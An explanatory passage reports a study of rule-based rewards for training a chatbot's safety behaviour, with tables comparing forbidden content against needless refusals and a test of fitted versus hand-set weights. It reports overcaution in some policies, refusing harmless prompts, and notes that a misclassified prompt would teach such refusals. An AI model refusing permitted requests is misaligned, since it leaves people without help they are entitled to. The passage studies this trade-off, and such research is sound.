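Offsets cancel in this loss, and the fit adapts the weights to the helpfulness model's scale. Suppose the helpfulness model scores forbidden content 3 points above a refusal, and the only rule score is 1 for forbidden content and 0 otherwise. A weight of −4 puts the refusal ahead by 1. If a retrained helpfulness model doubles the gap to 6, the old weight would leave the forbidden content ahead by 2, but a new fit would change the weight to −7. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of behaviour are enough. Before training a policy, the team can also measure how often the ideal response fails to rank first.

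Mu and colleagues compared three policies. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No forbidden content | No needless refusal | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages with equal weight. A developer who cared much more about avoiding forbidden content could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human comparisons. The evaluation also included only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, an outside classifier found no unsafe content in 95.2% of responses from the policy trained with rule-based rewards, 98.8% from the one trained with human safety data, and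 85.7% from the one trained with helpfulness data only.

To test whether fitting was necessary, the team also set weights by hand. They gave each response a bonus between −1 for forbidden content and +1 for an ideal answer, and tried the same bonuses multiplied by 10. These results are for a smaller policy. (The original's column headings for forbidden content and needless refusals appear to be swapped, judging by its text and its other results, so the table reverses them.)

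| Weights | No forbidden content | No needless refusal | Ideal style when refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Multiplying the bonuses by 10 changed the policy's behaviour considerably, as expected when adding scores whose relative scale is arbitrary. Fitting the weights reduced needless refusals and improved the wording of refusals, but slightly increased forbidden content. The advantage on the first two measures combined is small, with F1 scores of 94.1 for the fitted weights and about 93 for both hand-chosen sets.

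The method still relies on an absolute judgement, but of the prompt rather than the response. Before responses can be ranked, each prompt must be classified as calling for an answer, a firm refusal or a more sympathetic refusal, and each type has its own rules and weights. OpenAI automated this step for training. The automatic decisions matched human labels 85% of the time when they called for an answer and 90% of the time when they called for a firm refusal. If a harmless prompt were wrongly marked for refusal, even a perfectly fitted reward would teach the chatbot to refuse it.
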